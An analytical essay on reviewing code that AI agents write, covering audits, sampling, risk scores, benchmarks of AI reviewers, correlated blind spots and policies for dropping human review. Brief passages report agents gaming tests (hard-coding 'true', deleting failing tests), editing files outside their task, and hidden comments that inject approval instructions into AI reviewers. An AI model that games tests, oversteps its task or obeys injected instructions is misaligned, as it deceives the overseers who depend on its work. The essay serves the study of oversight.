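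Random sampling can give developers only a weak incentive to read the changes their agents write. Suppose, as a rough example, that a developer saves 45 minutes by not reading a change. The organisation samples one change in 30, a tenth of unread changes contain a fault, and reviewers find half of the faults. The chance that a reviewer catches her is 1 in 600, so if she cares only about her time, getting caught would have to take up 450 hours of it to deter her. If the reviewer also asks her to explain the change, he can find out that she hasn't read it even when it has no fault. The chance then rises to as much as 1 in 30, and losing 22.5 hours is enough to deter her. Most people would also want to avoid the embarrassment.

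*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes audits for companies that develop advanced AI. Independent auditors would choose pieces of work, some at random, and question the people responsible at short notice. Those people could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer. If they didn't understand the work, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. After repeated failures, the unit responsible would lose its permission to release anything. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including a failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance.

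No company has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues expect them to encourage care, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable did more to check automated systems. They also want no penalties for individuals, so that people admit what they don't know. The pressure to be careful would come from pausing the release instead. Someone who deliberately plants a security hole would be harder to deter, because if the audit samples one change in 30 and detects half the holes in those it samples, he has a 98% chance of getting it past the audit.

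### Keeping the sample random

Authors must not be able to predict which changes reviewers will check. If a team always samples on Mondays, someone in a hurry can merge on Tuesday to avoid review. The proposal for US tax audits gives every group of taxpayers some chance of an audit, however low its estimated risk, because people who know they are exempt may stop complying. In a software team, a program should draw the sample after the author has submitted the final version. If an author closes a sampled change and reopens it under another name, it should stay in the sample.

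Reviewers shouldn't choose the changes either, because they may prefer short ones or code they know. A partly random method can still produce an unrepresentative sample. In the study by Amaral and colleagues, the laboratory picked a technician by lot each day but then took the first 40 normal smears that person had read the day before, so mistakes from the end of a long shift may have been under-represented.

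People who don't answer can also spoil a sample. The Los Angeles area's air-quality regulator emailed 172 people whose names were on messages it had received about gas heaters. According to Government Technology, the regulator's cybersecurity team asked whether they had sent the message or authorised someone else to send it. Two said they had, three said they had not, and 167 did not reply, so the share of false names among the 172 could be anywhere from 2% to 99%. The regulator said it could not draw a definitive conclusion, and its executive officer said it was considering a more aggressive way to check. Choosing thirty of the senders at random and telephoning each until they answered would have been more informative than sending 172 emails and getting five replies.

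That check was about who sent the emails, and sampling would be a poor way to find the arguments in them. If staff read 300 random comments out of 20,000 and find no new point, up to 1% of the comments, or 200, could still contain one. A US federal agency has to answer a significant point even if only one person makes it, so a sample can test how well its staff or software grouped the comments but can't replace searching all of them for new points.

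### Checking the risk score

An organisation that reviews only flagged changes can't tell how many harmful ones its risk score misses. Suppose the score flags 1,000 of 10,000 changes, and reviewers stop six harmful ones. If reviewers detect half of the harmful changes they see, there were probably 12 among the flagged changes. To work out what share of all harmful changes the score flags, the organisation also needs to know how many were among the other 9,000.

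One month's sample of 300 is too small to estimate what share of harmful changes the score catches. If reviewers find no harmful changes in the sample, the score appears to catch 100%. If they find one, the estimated number of harmful changes among the 9,000 rises to 60, and the score appears to catch 17%. The true figure is 60%, which a single month's sample cannot produce. Over a year of sampling, finding one harmful change would imply 71% and finding two would imply 55%, but there is still about a 20% chance of finding none.

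When harm shows up quickly, tracing incidents back to the changes that caused them takes less work than reviewing a random sample and is more accurate. If all eight harmful changes cause outages within a month, the organisation can count them. It needs the sample for slower problems, such as security flaws that nobody notices for a year, and for problems that never produce an incident report.

The sample can also show whether ordinary faults become more common as the score rises. Reviewers might sort the unreviewed changes by score, split them into thirds and check 100 from each. If they find 2, 6 and 14 faults in the lowest, middle and highest thirds, the score is sorting changes sensibly, at least for faults of that kind. If they find about seven in each third, it isn't. This is worth checking because *Who Finishes the Job?* found only slight differences, in the data recorded by the time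 of the merge, between agents' pull requests that later needed a fix and those that didn't. The paper concludes that someone has to read the code and that teams should keep watching changes after they merge.

### Reviewing after the merge

A team that samples only to estimate harm can review the sampled changes after they merge. The estimate is just as good, and authors don't have to wait. Meta's RADAR already allows review after merging for some low-risk changes.

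But a late review prevents lasting harm only if the reviewer finds the problem before it does damage, or if the team can undo the damage. If a change charges the wrong tax on gift cards and a reviewer notices two days later, the shop can correct the code and refund its customers. If a change publishes customers' addresses, reverting it won't make the addresses private again. The team may be able to restore a deleted database from a backup, but it may not be able to recover money sent to a criminal. Duplicated code and weak tests usually do damage slowly enough for a review a week later to help.

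The important deadline for these reviews is often the release, since merged code may wait days before customers use it. A reviewer who finds a fault in that time can still prevent all harm to customers. The team needs to set a deadline because nobody is waiting for these reviews and they are easy to put off. Undoing a change also gets harder as developers build on it. If 30 later changes use a faulty refund function, the team can't revert the function without repairing those changes too.

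## Using AI to review

Risk scores and random samples help an organisation choose which changes people should read, but most changes still merge unread. An AI reviewer, which uses a language model to comment on, approve or reject proposed changes, can read them all. The best model in a benchmark by Yang and colleagues cost $2.97 per change, so the invented organisation could run it on all 10,000 of its monthly changes for about $30,000. People would still have to deal with the results, which can take more time than the AI reviewer saves.

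### Four uses

Suppose a colleague has to review a 600-line change to how the shop handles gift-card refunds. He can ask an AI reviewer to explain what the change is for, which files matter and what other code depends on them. This saves him some of the work of understanding the change, and that work can be most of the review if the code is unfamiliar. But he has to check the explanation against the code, or he may misunderstand the change from the start. At Microsoft, Newman and colleagues found that 79% of the people who used AI for review used it to understand a change and guide their own reading.

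An AI reviewer can suggest comments, for example that refunds round down in one file and up in another. The human reviewer then doesn't have to find and describe the problem, but someone has to judge whether each comment is right, and the author of the change has to answer it.

AI can also mark the lines that most need a careful look. If it marks 40 lines in a 600-line change, the reviewer saves the time it would take to study the other 560, but may miss a mistake in one of them.

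An AI reviewer that approves or rejects changes without a human saves the most human work. But the organisation then has to deal with incidents after wrong approvals and complaints after wrong rejections, and it ends up with code that no second person has read. Meta's RADAR lets its AI reviewer approve changes, but only in combination with a risk score and other checks.

AI review is already common. GitHub reports in *Agent pull requests are everywhere* that its Copilot tool has carried out more than 60 million reviews, and that more than one in five code reviews on GitHub involve an agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found 12,975 agent-written pull requests with a recorded review in popular repositories, and 59% of them had been reviewed only by agents.

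### Which bugs AI reviewers find

Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people had confirmed and fixed, and human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge. Each AI reviewer could search the project and run its code, and nobody told it there was a bug to find. It produced a list of findings ranked by severity, and a panel of three models judged whether any finding matched the known bug.

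The best of the ten models, Claude Opus 5, included the bug in its first five findings for 71.9% of the changes. Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, did so for 47.7%. The newest models tested were from July 2026, so later ones probably do better.

AI reviewers did worse on long changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file, such as code, tests and configuration. They also missed more bugs in bug fixes, perhaps because they focused on whether the fix worked and overlooked what it broke. The odds of detecting a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required knowledge of other code or of how the program runs.

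That last weakness matters most in companies. Yang and colleagues also tested 800 changes from two large private repositories, where detection was up to 25.5% lower. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, and this difference explained about a fifth of the gap in detection. Models may also have seen some of the open-source bugs and their fixes during training, which could explain more of the gap.

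Across six leading models, the AI reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and reported a finding about it in 80.2%, but they identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code.

People and AI reviewers overlooked different problems. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. People were better at noticing hard-to-maintain code and worse at noticing severe bugs. If human reviewers still caught every bug they had caught before, they and Opus 5 would together find 82.1% of the known bugs.

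### What false alarms cost

The benchmark measured how many known bugs the AI reviewers found, but not how often they raised false alarms. Suppose the invented organisation's AI reviewer detects 60% of harmful changes and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It then flags 12 of the 20 harmful changes and 499 of the 9,980 harmless ones, 511 in total. If *p* is the harmful share of all changes, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false alarms, the harmful share of flagged changes is

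pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here that is 2.3%, or about 42 false alarms for every real one. Thorough reviews of all 511 changes would take 383 hours, half of the reviewers' time. Since harmful changes are so rare, the workload depends almost entirely on the rate of false alarms:

| Harmless changes wrongly flagged | Changes flagged | Harmful share of those | Hours to review them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 112 | 10.7% | 84 |
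| 5% | 511 | 2.3% | 383 |
| 10% | 1,010 | 1.2% | 757 |
| 20% | 2,008 | 0.6% | 1,506 |

With a 10% false alarm rate, the AI reviewer is no more useful than the earlier example risk score, which flags a tenth of all changes and catches 60% of the harmful ones. Making the reviewer more sensitive can also add too much work for too little benefit. If a new setting raised detection from 60% to 70% but doubled false alarms from 5% to 10%, people would spend about 375 more hours to see two more harmful changes.

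These figures assume that the AI reviewer flags a change or stays silent. If it comments on everything, someone has to read the comments. Opus 5 wrote an average of 6.3 findings per change in the benchmark, which would be about 63,000 a month in the invented organisation. At one minute each, reading them would take more than 1,000 hours, and its reviewers have 750. Showing only the top findings saves time but loses some bugs:

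| Findings shown per change | Known bugs among them | Maximum reading time for 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 167 hours |
| 3 | 63% | 500 hours |
| 5 | 72% | 833 hours |

Every change in the benchmark contained a bug, so an AI reviewer may report fewer findings on ordinary changes. Some of the other findings were presumably real problems too. Yang and colleagues recommend asking for more comprehensive reviews, which raised the share of bugs that GPT-5.6 Sol found by 5.3 percentage points at a similar computing cost. But the model also wrote 48% more findings, and the time people need to read them matters when choosing how to instruct an AI reviewer.

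The share of AI suggestions that developers adopt gives some idea of how many are useful. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined suggested replacements for specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 56.5% of the 25,673 suggestions from people and 16.6% of the 88,011 from AI agents. They therefore adopted about 14,500 suggestions from each group, but left about 73,000 AI suggestions unused, compared with 11,000 human ones.

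Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 unused AI suggestions that someone had replied to. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect and 16.4% were unnecessary, but in 24.0% of cases the developer had fixed the code in a different way, so the AI agent may well have found a real problem. Adoption rates may also overstate the quality of human reviewers' suggestions, because it is harder to ignore a colleague whose approval you need.

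Older models were probably noisier. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) compared GPT-4 Turbo with human reviewers on 179 pull requests. The model suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as the reviewers did but found only 10% of the problems they had raised. The researchers considered about 40% of a sample of its other comments meaningful.

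*60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* is GitHub's own account of how it evaluates its product. GitHub tests Copilot on code with known problems, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, and measures whether authors resolve the flagged problems before merging. Reactions and corrections don't reveal bugs that Copilot missed, and an author may make a pointless correction because that is quicker than arguing.

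### Faster decisions and more to review

Projects that adopted AI reviewers often reached decisions sooner, but it is less clear whether people had less work. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. Each project had moved from human review to language models that only comment, and then to agents that can also search the project and run tools.

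| How the project adopted AI reviewers | Days to a decision per 1,000 changed lines, before AI | The same, with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Slowly at first, then rapidly once agents arrived | 10.4 | 5.9 |
| Rapidly from the start | 5.4 | 5.3 (no significant change) |

The measure divides by the length of the change, so it also falls when changes get longer but decisions take as long as before. There was no comparison group of projects without AI.

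Zhong and colleagues conclude that the faster decisions did not bring better reviews, but they counted "review smells" rather than defects. These smells are signs of a possibly poor process, such as very large changes or missing descriptions. They were more common in reviews that involved AI, mainly because of one smell, in which the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes. An AI reviewer that a project runs on every change fits that definition, so the increase does not show that reviews became worse.

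The extra speed may also attract more work. GitHub released Copilot's AI reviewer for public testing in February 2025. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who began using it with 1,902 who did not. Adopters reviewed about 10% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with 14% more review comments on each. Pull requests from people jumped in the first month but eventually fell below the comparison group's level, while those from bots kept rising. The bots were mostly simple programs that do routine jobs, not coding agents.

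Xu and colleagues suggest that the prospect of instant feedback encouraged people to submit more. However, maintainers may have started using Copilot because they expected a busy period. The study also counted only the pull requests that maintainers reviewed, so part of the rise could be due to Copilot helping them review more. The first-month jump is especially doubtful because maintainers are more likely to first encounter Copilot in a month when they review a lot. The researchers left out the first pull request Copilot reviewed, but this only partly corrects the problem.

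Copilot's reviews only slightly sped up the merging of pull requests written by people. At any given moment, a pull request that Copilot had reviewed was about 4% more likely to merge than one it had not. The advantage shrank as changes got longer.

The developers at Microsoft were more enthusiastic. Of those who answered Newman and colleagues' questions about AI review, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. But using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up with the volume.

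### Reviewers who look only where the AI points

AI comments might not save time, partly because people have to check them. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 professional developers to review programs of 75 to 528 lines in which the researchers had planted problems. The developers completed 72 reviews: a third without help, a third starting from a review by GPT-4, and a third starting from a review that correctly listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this last kind of review themselves but presented it as AI output.

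Developers who were given GPT-4's review kept 89% of its points in their final reviews. These developers reported more minor problems than developers without help, but no greater number of serious ones. With either kind of ready-made review, developers concentrated on the places it mentioned, and they were neither faster nor more confident than those working without one.

GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, so its failure to help with serious problems is mostly of historical interest. The results with the complete list are more relevant because that list imitated a perfect AI reviewer. Even with that list, developers took about as long as they did without help, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. But the experiment included only 24 reviews of each kind, so it could have missed a moderate time saving.

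Later behaviour on GitHub also suggests that some people leave the inspection to the AI reviewer. In the study of 1.02 million pull requests, Zhong and colleagues looked at reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents. In 75% to 95% of these, agents inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. One reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the change was merged. Some of these people may have read the code carefully without writing more.

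Some invented figures show when such reliance does harm. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 50% of defects. With AI comments, she confirms 90% of the defects they point to but finds only 20% of the others, because she hardly looks elsewhere. If the comments point to 60% of the defects, she finds

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%

If the AI reviewer points to only 30% of the defects, the human reviewer finds 41%, which is fewer than she would have found alone. The AI reviewer has to point to at least 43% of the defects to help. The best model in the benchmark was well above that threshold on open-source code, but above it by a smaller margin on private code.

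One remedy, recommended by Crupi and colleagues, is for a person to review the change first and then use AI as an additional check. In the example, the reviewer would find 50% of the defects by herself. If the AI comments then pointed to 60% of the defects she had missed and she confirmed 90% of those, she would find another 27% of the total, bringing her to 77%. She would also have a record of what she found without help, so the organisation could tell if her own reviewing got worse.

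However, this takes longer than reviewing without AI. If checking the AI's comments added ten minutes to each 45-minute review, the invented organisation could thoroughly review only about 818 changes a month instead of 1,000. It might therefore ask people to review first only for the riskiest changes. Zhong and colleagues found that reviews in which people commented first and a language model joined later took longer than reviews by people alone, and contained a median of four human comments instead of two. But difficult changes may have attracted both more discussion and more help from the model.

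Alternatively, the author can address the AI's comments before asking a colleague for a review, so that the comments don't steer the colleague's attention. Tufano and colleagues mention this use but did not test it. It takes no reviewer time, but a colleague who knows that an AI has already checked the change may read it less carefully.

An organisation can measure over-reliance by hiding the AI comments in a random half of its human reviews and planting defects in both halves, including some that the AI reviewer is known to miss. If people find fewer of the defects that the AI misses when they can see its comments, the comments are drawing their attention away from the rest of the code.

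### When the writer and the reviewer miss the same bugs

If an AI reviewer approves changes alone, no human will notice what it missed. In the invented organisation, the AI reviewer flags 511 changes and would approve the other 9,489, of which 8 are harmful. Its approval lowers the chance that a change is harmful from 0.2% to 0.08%. That is a useful reduction, and the AI reviewer's 60% detection rate is much better than the 6.7% estimated earlier for a 4.5-minute human review. But these benefits depend on the AI reviewer doing as well on the organisation's own changes as it did in tests.

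Some evidence suggests that changes are less likely to be merged without human comments. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that, among agent-written pull requests, 45.2% of the 281 with comments only from AI reviewers were merged, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 with comments only from people. This doesn't show that the AI comments caused the difference, because people may choose to comment on the changes they want, and the AI reviewers in the study never formally approved or rejected anything.

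A more serious concern is that the reviewing model may share the weaknesses of the model that wrote the change. Suppose agents write all of the organisation's changes and check their own work before submitting it. They write 50 harmful changes a month and catch 60% of them, which leaves the 20 that reach review. The AI reviewer would also catch 60% of the original 50. How many of the remaining 20 it catches depends on how much the two models' misses overlap.

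If *d* is each model's detection rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss the same defect is

(1 − d)² + ρd(1 − d)

Dividing this by 1 − d, the chance that the writing model misses it, gives the reviewing model's chance of missing it too. The reviewing model therefore catches a share of d(1 − ρ) of the defects that reach it:

| Correlation between misses | Harmful changes caught, of 20 | Harmful changes merged |
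|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 12 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 14 |
| 1 (identical) | 0 | 20 |

A correlation of 0.5 halves the benefit of the second check. It doesn't reduce the false alarms, so there would now be 83 for every harmful change caught.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that AI reviewers often miss the same bugs. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 65.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge. If repeated reviews missed bugs independently, three would together find 1 − 0.344³, or 96%. When the researchers had an agent combine three reviews into one list, its first five findings included only 68.0% of the bugs. Combining reviews from three different models gave 66.8%, so using different models did not help by itself. The combining step may explain some of the shortfall, since the agent could have left out correct findings or ranked them below the first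 five.

Human reviewers' misses overlapped less with those of the AI reviewer, Opus 5. The correlation works out to about 0.17, although the half-and-half mix of bugs in the benchmark affects this figure.

A model could be worse at reviewing its own code than code written by others, because the misunderstanding that led it to write a bug may also lead it to approve it. Self-review is common. Zhong and colleagues found that the same agent had written the code in 94% of the 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code.

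Switching to a different model may not help if both models rely on the same false statement. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model in the benchmark accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both stated what the code was meant to do. Agents usually write such descriptions for their own changes. An organisation can give the AI reviewer the original request and withhold the agent's description until the reviewer has listed its findings.

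Running the code also provides evidence that doesn't depend on what the author wrote. When reviewing a change to GitExtensions, a program for managing code, Opus 5 installed the build tools and showed that a necessary file was missing from the published program. The organisation can find out how much its own models' misses overlap by collecting defects that its agents wrote and that escaped review, putting the original changes through the AI reviewer again, and counting how many of the defects it catches. A detection rate from a benchmark of older, mostly human-written changes doesn't measure this overlap.

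## Deciding when to drop human review and when to slow production

Even with a cap on submissions, a risk score and an AI reviewer, the invented organisation produces more changes than its people can read. It can let the rest merge without human review, find more reviewers, or produce fewer changes. The software company StrongDM and a team at OpenAI no longer require people to review code, while others insist that a person approve every change.

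### What each option costs and prevents

Suppose again that 10,000 changes arrive in a month and 20 of them would cause an incident. A thorough review takes 45 minutes and finds a harmful defect half of the time. The options then compare as follows:

| Option | Hours of human review | Harmful changes stopped | Harmful changes merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough review of every change | 7,500 | 10 | 10 |
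| 4.5-minute review of every change | 750 | 1.3 | 18.7 |
| Thorough review of 1,000 random changes | 750 | 1 | 19 |
| Thorough review of the riskiest 1,000 | 750 | 6 | 14 |
| Thorough review of 700 flagged changes and 300 random unflagged ones | 750 | 4.3 | 15.7 |
| AI review of everything, then thorough human review of the 511 changes it flags | 383 | 6 to 10.8 | 9.2 to 14 |
| AI review of everything, blocking all 511 changes it flags | 0 | 12 | 8 |
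| Only 1,000 changes accepted, all thoroughly reviewed | 750 | 1 | 1 |

When people check the changes the AI reviewer flags, they stop six harmful changes if they search for the defects without help, and 10.8 if the AI's comments point to the defects and people confirm 90% of them.

On these figures, an AI reviewer working alone stops more harmful changes than people who thoroughly review everything. But it also blocks 499 harmless changes, and it stops that many harmful ones only if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the agents that wrote the code. If the correlation between its misses and theirs were 0.5, it would stop six harmful changes, the same number as people who review the 1,000 riskiest changes.

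Accepting only 1,000 changes leaves the fewest harmful ones in the code because the organisation merges so few. About one merged change in 1,000 is harmful, the same share as under thorough review of everything. Compared with triage, the organisation avoids 13 incidents and gives up about 9,000 changes, or roughly 700 for each incident avoided. Those changes may be worth less than one would expect from their number, because AI raised the number of pull requests far more than the number of releases among the developers whom Demirer and colleagues studied.

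The organisation could find more reviewers, but thorough review of everything would take about half of its 100 developers' working time. The median respondent in the Microsoft survey by Newman and colleagues spent six to ten hours a week on review. At ten hours a week each, 100 developers could thoroughly review about 5,800 changes a month. Going from triage to full review would take 6,750 more hours and stop four more harmful changes, or about 1,700 hours for each change stopped. A bank might spend that much time on its payment system, but few companies would spend it on all the code they write.

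A smaller increase in review time may still be worthwhile. Microsoft's reviewers rated eight ways to manage their attention, and spending more time on review tied for the highest rating with being selective within a change. Only 34% had spent more time on review.

### The case for taking people out

StrongDM, which builds security infrastructure, bars people on its AI team from writing or reviewing code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how the team checks the code instead. The team's agents first learned to pass narrow tests by cheating, for example by writing code that always returned "true", so the team wrote "scenarios" that describe what a user does from start to finish. It often kept these outside the codebase so that agents could not adjust them. A language model judges the results, and the team measures the share of attempts that would probably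 satisfy the user. The team also built working imitations of Slack, Jira, Google Docs and other services, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching real accounts.

If 3,000 independent runs all succeed, the failure rate is probably below 0.1% for the situations the scenarios cover. That is much better evidence than a hurried approval. But a human reviewer might notice a situation that nobody thought to cover, such as a refund to a closed account. The judging model could also misunderstand a requirement in the same way as the agent that wrote the code. McCarthy gives no figures for defects or incidents, so we can't tell whether StrongDM's code is safer or more dangerous than reviewed code.

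The method is also expensive. McCarthy advises spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer. For the invented organisation's 100 developers, that would be about $2 million in a month of 20 working days, though this covers writing the code as well as testing it. By comparison, AI review of all 10,000 changes costs about $30,000.

OpenAI's experiment is better documented. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that started with three engineers and built an internal product of about a million lines in five months. Agents wrote all of the code and tests and reviewed one another's changes, while human review was optional. At 200 lines an hour, reading a million lines would take 5,000 hours, about twice what three people work in five months. The team could not have kept up that speed if people had been required to review every change thoroughly.

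Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That was probably true of this product, which had hundreds of internal users and some outside testers. If a button stopped working, an agent could fix it the same day. But whether a mistake can safely be left for later correction depends mainly on the harm it does, and a later fix can't undo permanent harm.

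Letting changes through did create extra work for the team. Agents copied patterns already in the code, including bad ones, and engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote down their standards and had agents look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can check in under a minute. Lopopolo does not report a defect or incident rate and says that nobody yet knows how coherent such a codebase will remain over several years.

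Lopopolo says that people at OpenAI set the priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check the outcomes, but not who is responsible when an unread change does harm. Lopopolo also covers only one product and gives no figure for how much of OpenAI's other code or research people still check. OpenAI no longer accepts any outside code in the public repository of its Codex agent. Its stated reason, quoted by Treude and Baltes, is that writing the code is fairly easy with Codex itself.

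Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's rules upend how we assign responsibility for software, and that regulation is not ready for this. A company can partly address this by naming a person who decides which kinds of change may skip review and answers for the results.

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) makes the fullest argument for ending mandatory human review. He claims that agents can now serve every purpose of review at lower cost, and that having agents write code while people approve it is a dead end. In his view, people cannot keep up, so their approvals delay delivery and give a false sense of safety.

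Monperrus's point about keeping up is hard to dispute, but his evidence on quality is weaker. Much of it comes from SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix problems that someone has already described. The best score rose from under 2% to more than 70% in about two years, but noticing a problem that nobody has described is a different skill. In the bug-detection benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the best AI reviewer missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. Monperrus supports his claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code with a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, which was published long before coding agents existed.

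Monperrus also discusses several objections, including that the writing and reviewing models may share blind spots and that an attacker can hide instructions in a code comment telling the AI reviewer to approve the change. He accepts that nobody has fully solved the problem of hidden instructions. For missed defects, he suggests requiring several independent agents to agree, but combining reviews from three models hardly helped in the benchmark.

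He is also too optimistic in expecting agents' explanations to spread knowledge better than a busy colleague's comments. When Newman and colleagues asked people at Microsoft, 62% said review now felt less like a chance to mentor, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee hesitated to let his agent review unattended because reviewing was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

Monperrus still keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. Even among people who want change, few propose abolishing human review outright. Treude and Baltes found a position on pull requests in 44 documents, and in only one was that position to abolish both pull requests and human review.

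### The case for a person on every change

OWASP, an organisation that publishes security advice, takes the opposite view to StrongDM. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* requires a human owner for every AI-written change and a developer's approval before the change merges. Approval means the developer has reviewed and understood the change, and an AI reviewer's approval cannot replace it.

OWASP has good reason to distrust automatic checks. Agents sometimes make tests pass by deleting failing ones or by testing less strictly, so a passing test suite is poor evidence that the code works if the same agent wrote both. Agents also edit files that nobody asked them to touch, and reviewers focused on the requested change overlook those edits.

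Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used version of Linux, requires contributors to understand, review and test AI output before they submit it, but does not require a second person to look at it (*General Resolution*, 2026). This is less strict than the description by Newman and colleagues, who list Debian alongside OWASP as requiring human review of all pull requests. Debian encourages contributors to disclose their use of AI but does not require it. In the vote on the resolution, 287 voters preferred the winning proposal to a ban on AI-written contributions, and 115 preferred the ban (Debian, 2026).

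The best argument for these rules is that a developer who must answer for a change has a reason to read it. The rules also keep people familiar with the code they will have to repair.

However, OWASP's rule that a person must understand every change works only if the organisation produces no more changes than its people can understand, and OWASP sets no limit on how many changes one developer may approve. If the invented organisation adopted the rule and still produced 10,000 changes, reviewers would have to confirm that they understood each change after 4.5 minutes. They would stop 1.3 harmful changes a month, compared with six under triage, although the audit trail would look perfect. At the company where AI review overtook human review, half of the pull requests already received only a silent approval.

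*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem grows with time, because long use of AI weakens the mental abilities needed for good oversight. It calls on designers to support critical judgement, counteract the loss of skill, and treat overseers' needs as seriously as the agents' capabilities. The Microsoft survey is consistent with part of this argument: 56% felt more mentally drained by review than before AI-assisted coding (24% disagreed), and 53% had less patience and focus for it (19% disagreed). These results show tiredness, which a smaller workload might cure, but not a lasting loss of skill.

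### Keeping people for intent, design and risk

Many developers have already moved to a middle position. In the Microsoft survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Tests and AI reviewers check for low-level mistakes, while people ask whether a change should exist and whether it fits the rest of the system.

Human reviewers may know things about the business that an agent doesn't. A reviewer may remember from a meeting, for example, that the shop plans to stop selling gift cards next year. Lopopolo notes that an agent can't use knowledge that exists only in chat threads or people's heads, so his team keeps writing more of it down in the repository. Until a team records such knowledge, a colleague is often the only one who can tell that a well-written change solves the wrong problem.

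But reviewing a change's intent doesn't catch mistakes in its details. One person interviewed by Newman and colleagues described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way people normally viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. Of those surveyed, 40% reported seeing subtly incorrect code more often than before, and 26% less often. If people stop reading the details, the AI reviewer and the tests have to catch these mistakes, and the organisation needs to know how many they catch.

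Treude and Baltes report that the Rust project, by contrast, accepts AI-written changes only if the contributor has arranged them in advance and they are noncritical, well tested and well reviewed. Reviewers may close anything else without discussion. This policy keeps AI-written changes out of critical code instead of relying on people to inspect them there.

Meta's RADAR has the largest record of changes merging without human review, but that record covers only changes RADAR had selected as safe. There is even less evidence for the other ways of dividing the work. Fourteen of the documents that Treude and Baltes reviewed describe sorting reviews by risk, but none of the measurements in their collection tested whether this or any other remedy improved review.

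### What the rules require

External rules limit this choice for some organisations. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), for example, requires organisations that handle payment cards to separate the roles of people who work on code before release from those of people who run the live system, so that "only reviewed and approved changes are deployed". This separation is meant to catch errors and to make fraud harder, since two people would have to conspire. Small teams can use other controls, such as giving one developer separate accounts for the two roles.

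According to the copy on WithPCI, the standard allows reviews to be manual, automated or both, so a person does not have to read the code. If an organisation uses manual review, requirement 6.2.3.1, also copied on WithPCI, requires that the reviewer is not the author and knows about secure coding, and that management approves the change before release.

The PCI Security Standards Council's non-binding *AI Principles* also say that AI should not give management-level approvals and that a company should not automate everything from writing code to releasing it. StrongDM's rules would therefore fit the principles only if a person still took responsibility for the process. That person would not need to approve each change. For software patches, the Council accepts anything from one blanket approval to a separate decision for every system, depending on the risk.

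Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a public company's management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year, but it does not mention code review. Companies and their auditors usually conclude that a person who changes an accounting system should not be able to deploy the change alone.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The article covers systems such as software that screens job applicants, but generally not the AI agent that wrote that software. Under an amendment that The National Law Review reported in July 2026, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into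 products that already have EU safety rules.

None of these provisions limits how many changes one person may approve in a day. The payment-card standard comes closest, with an objective that requires manual review to be effective at finding security vulnerabilities. An assessor could reasonably doubt that review is effective when the reviewer spends 4.5 minutes on each change, especially if the company has never measured what its reviewers find.

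### Which changes can go unreviewed

For each kind of change, a team can ask how reversible the harm would be, how quickly it would show, how well tests cover it, and whether anyone knows the detection rate of the review. A simple formula connects the answers. Let *p* be the chance that a change is harmful, *d* the detection rate, *C* the cost of an incident in hours of work and *t* the time that a review takes. Review prevents more loss than it costs if

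p × d × C > t

In the invented organisation, 1.2% of flagged changes are harmful. If review catches half of these, a 45-minute review saves more time than it takes, on average, when an incident takes up more than 125 hours. For the other 9,000 changes, the threshold is about 1,700 hours.

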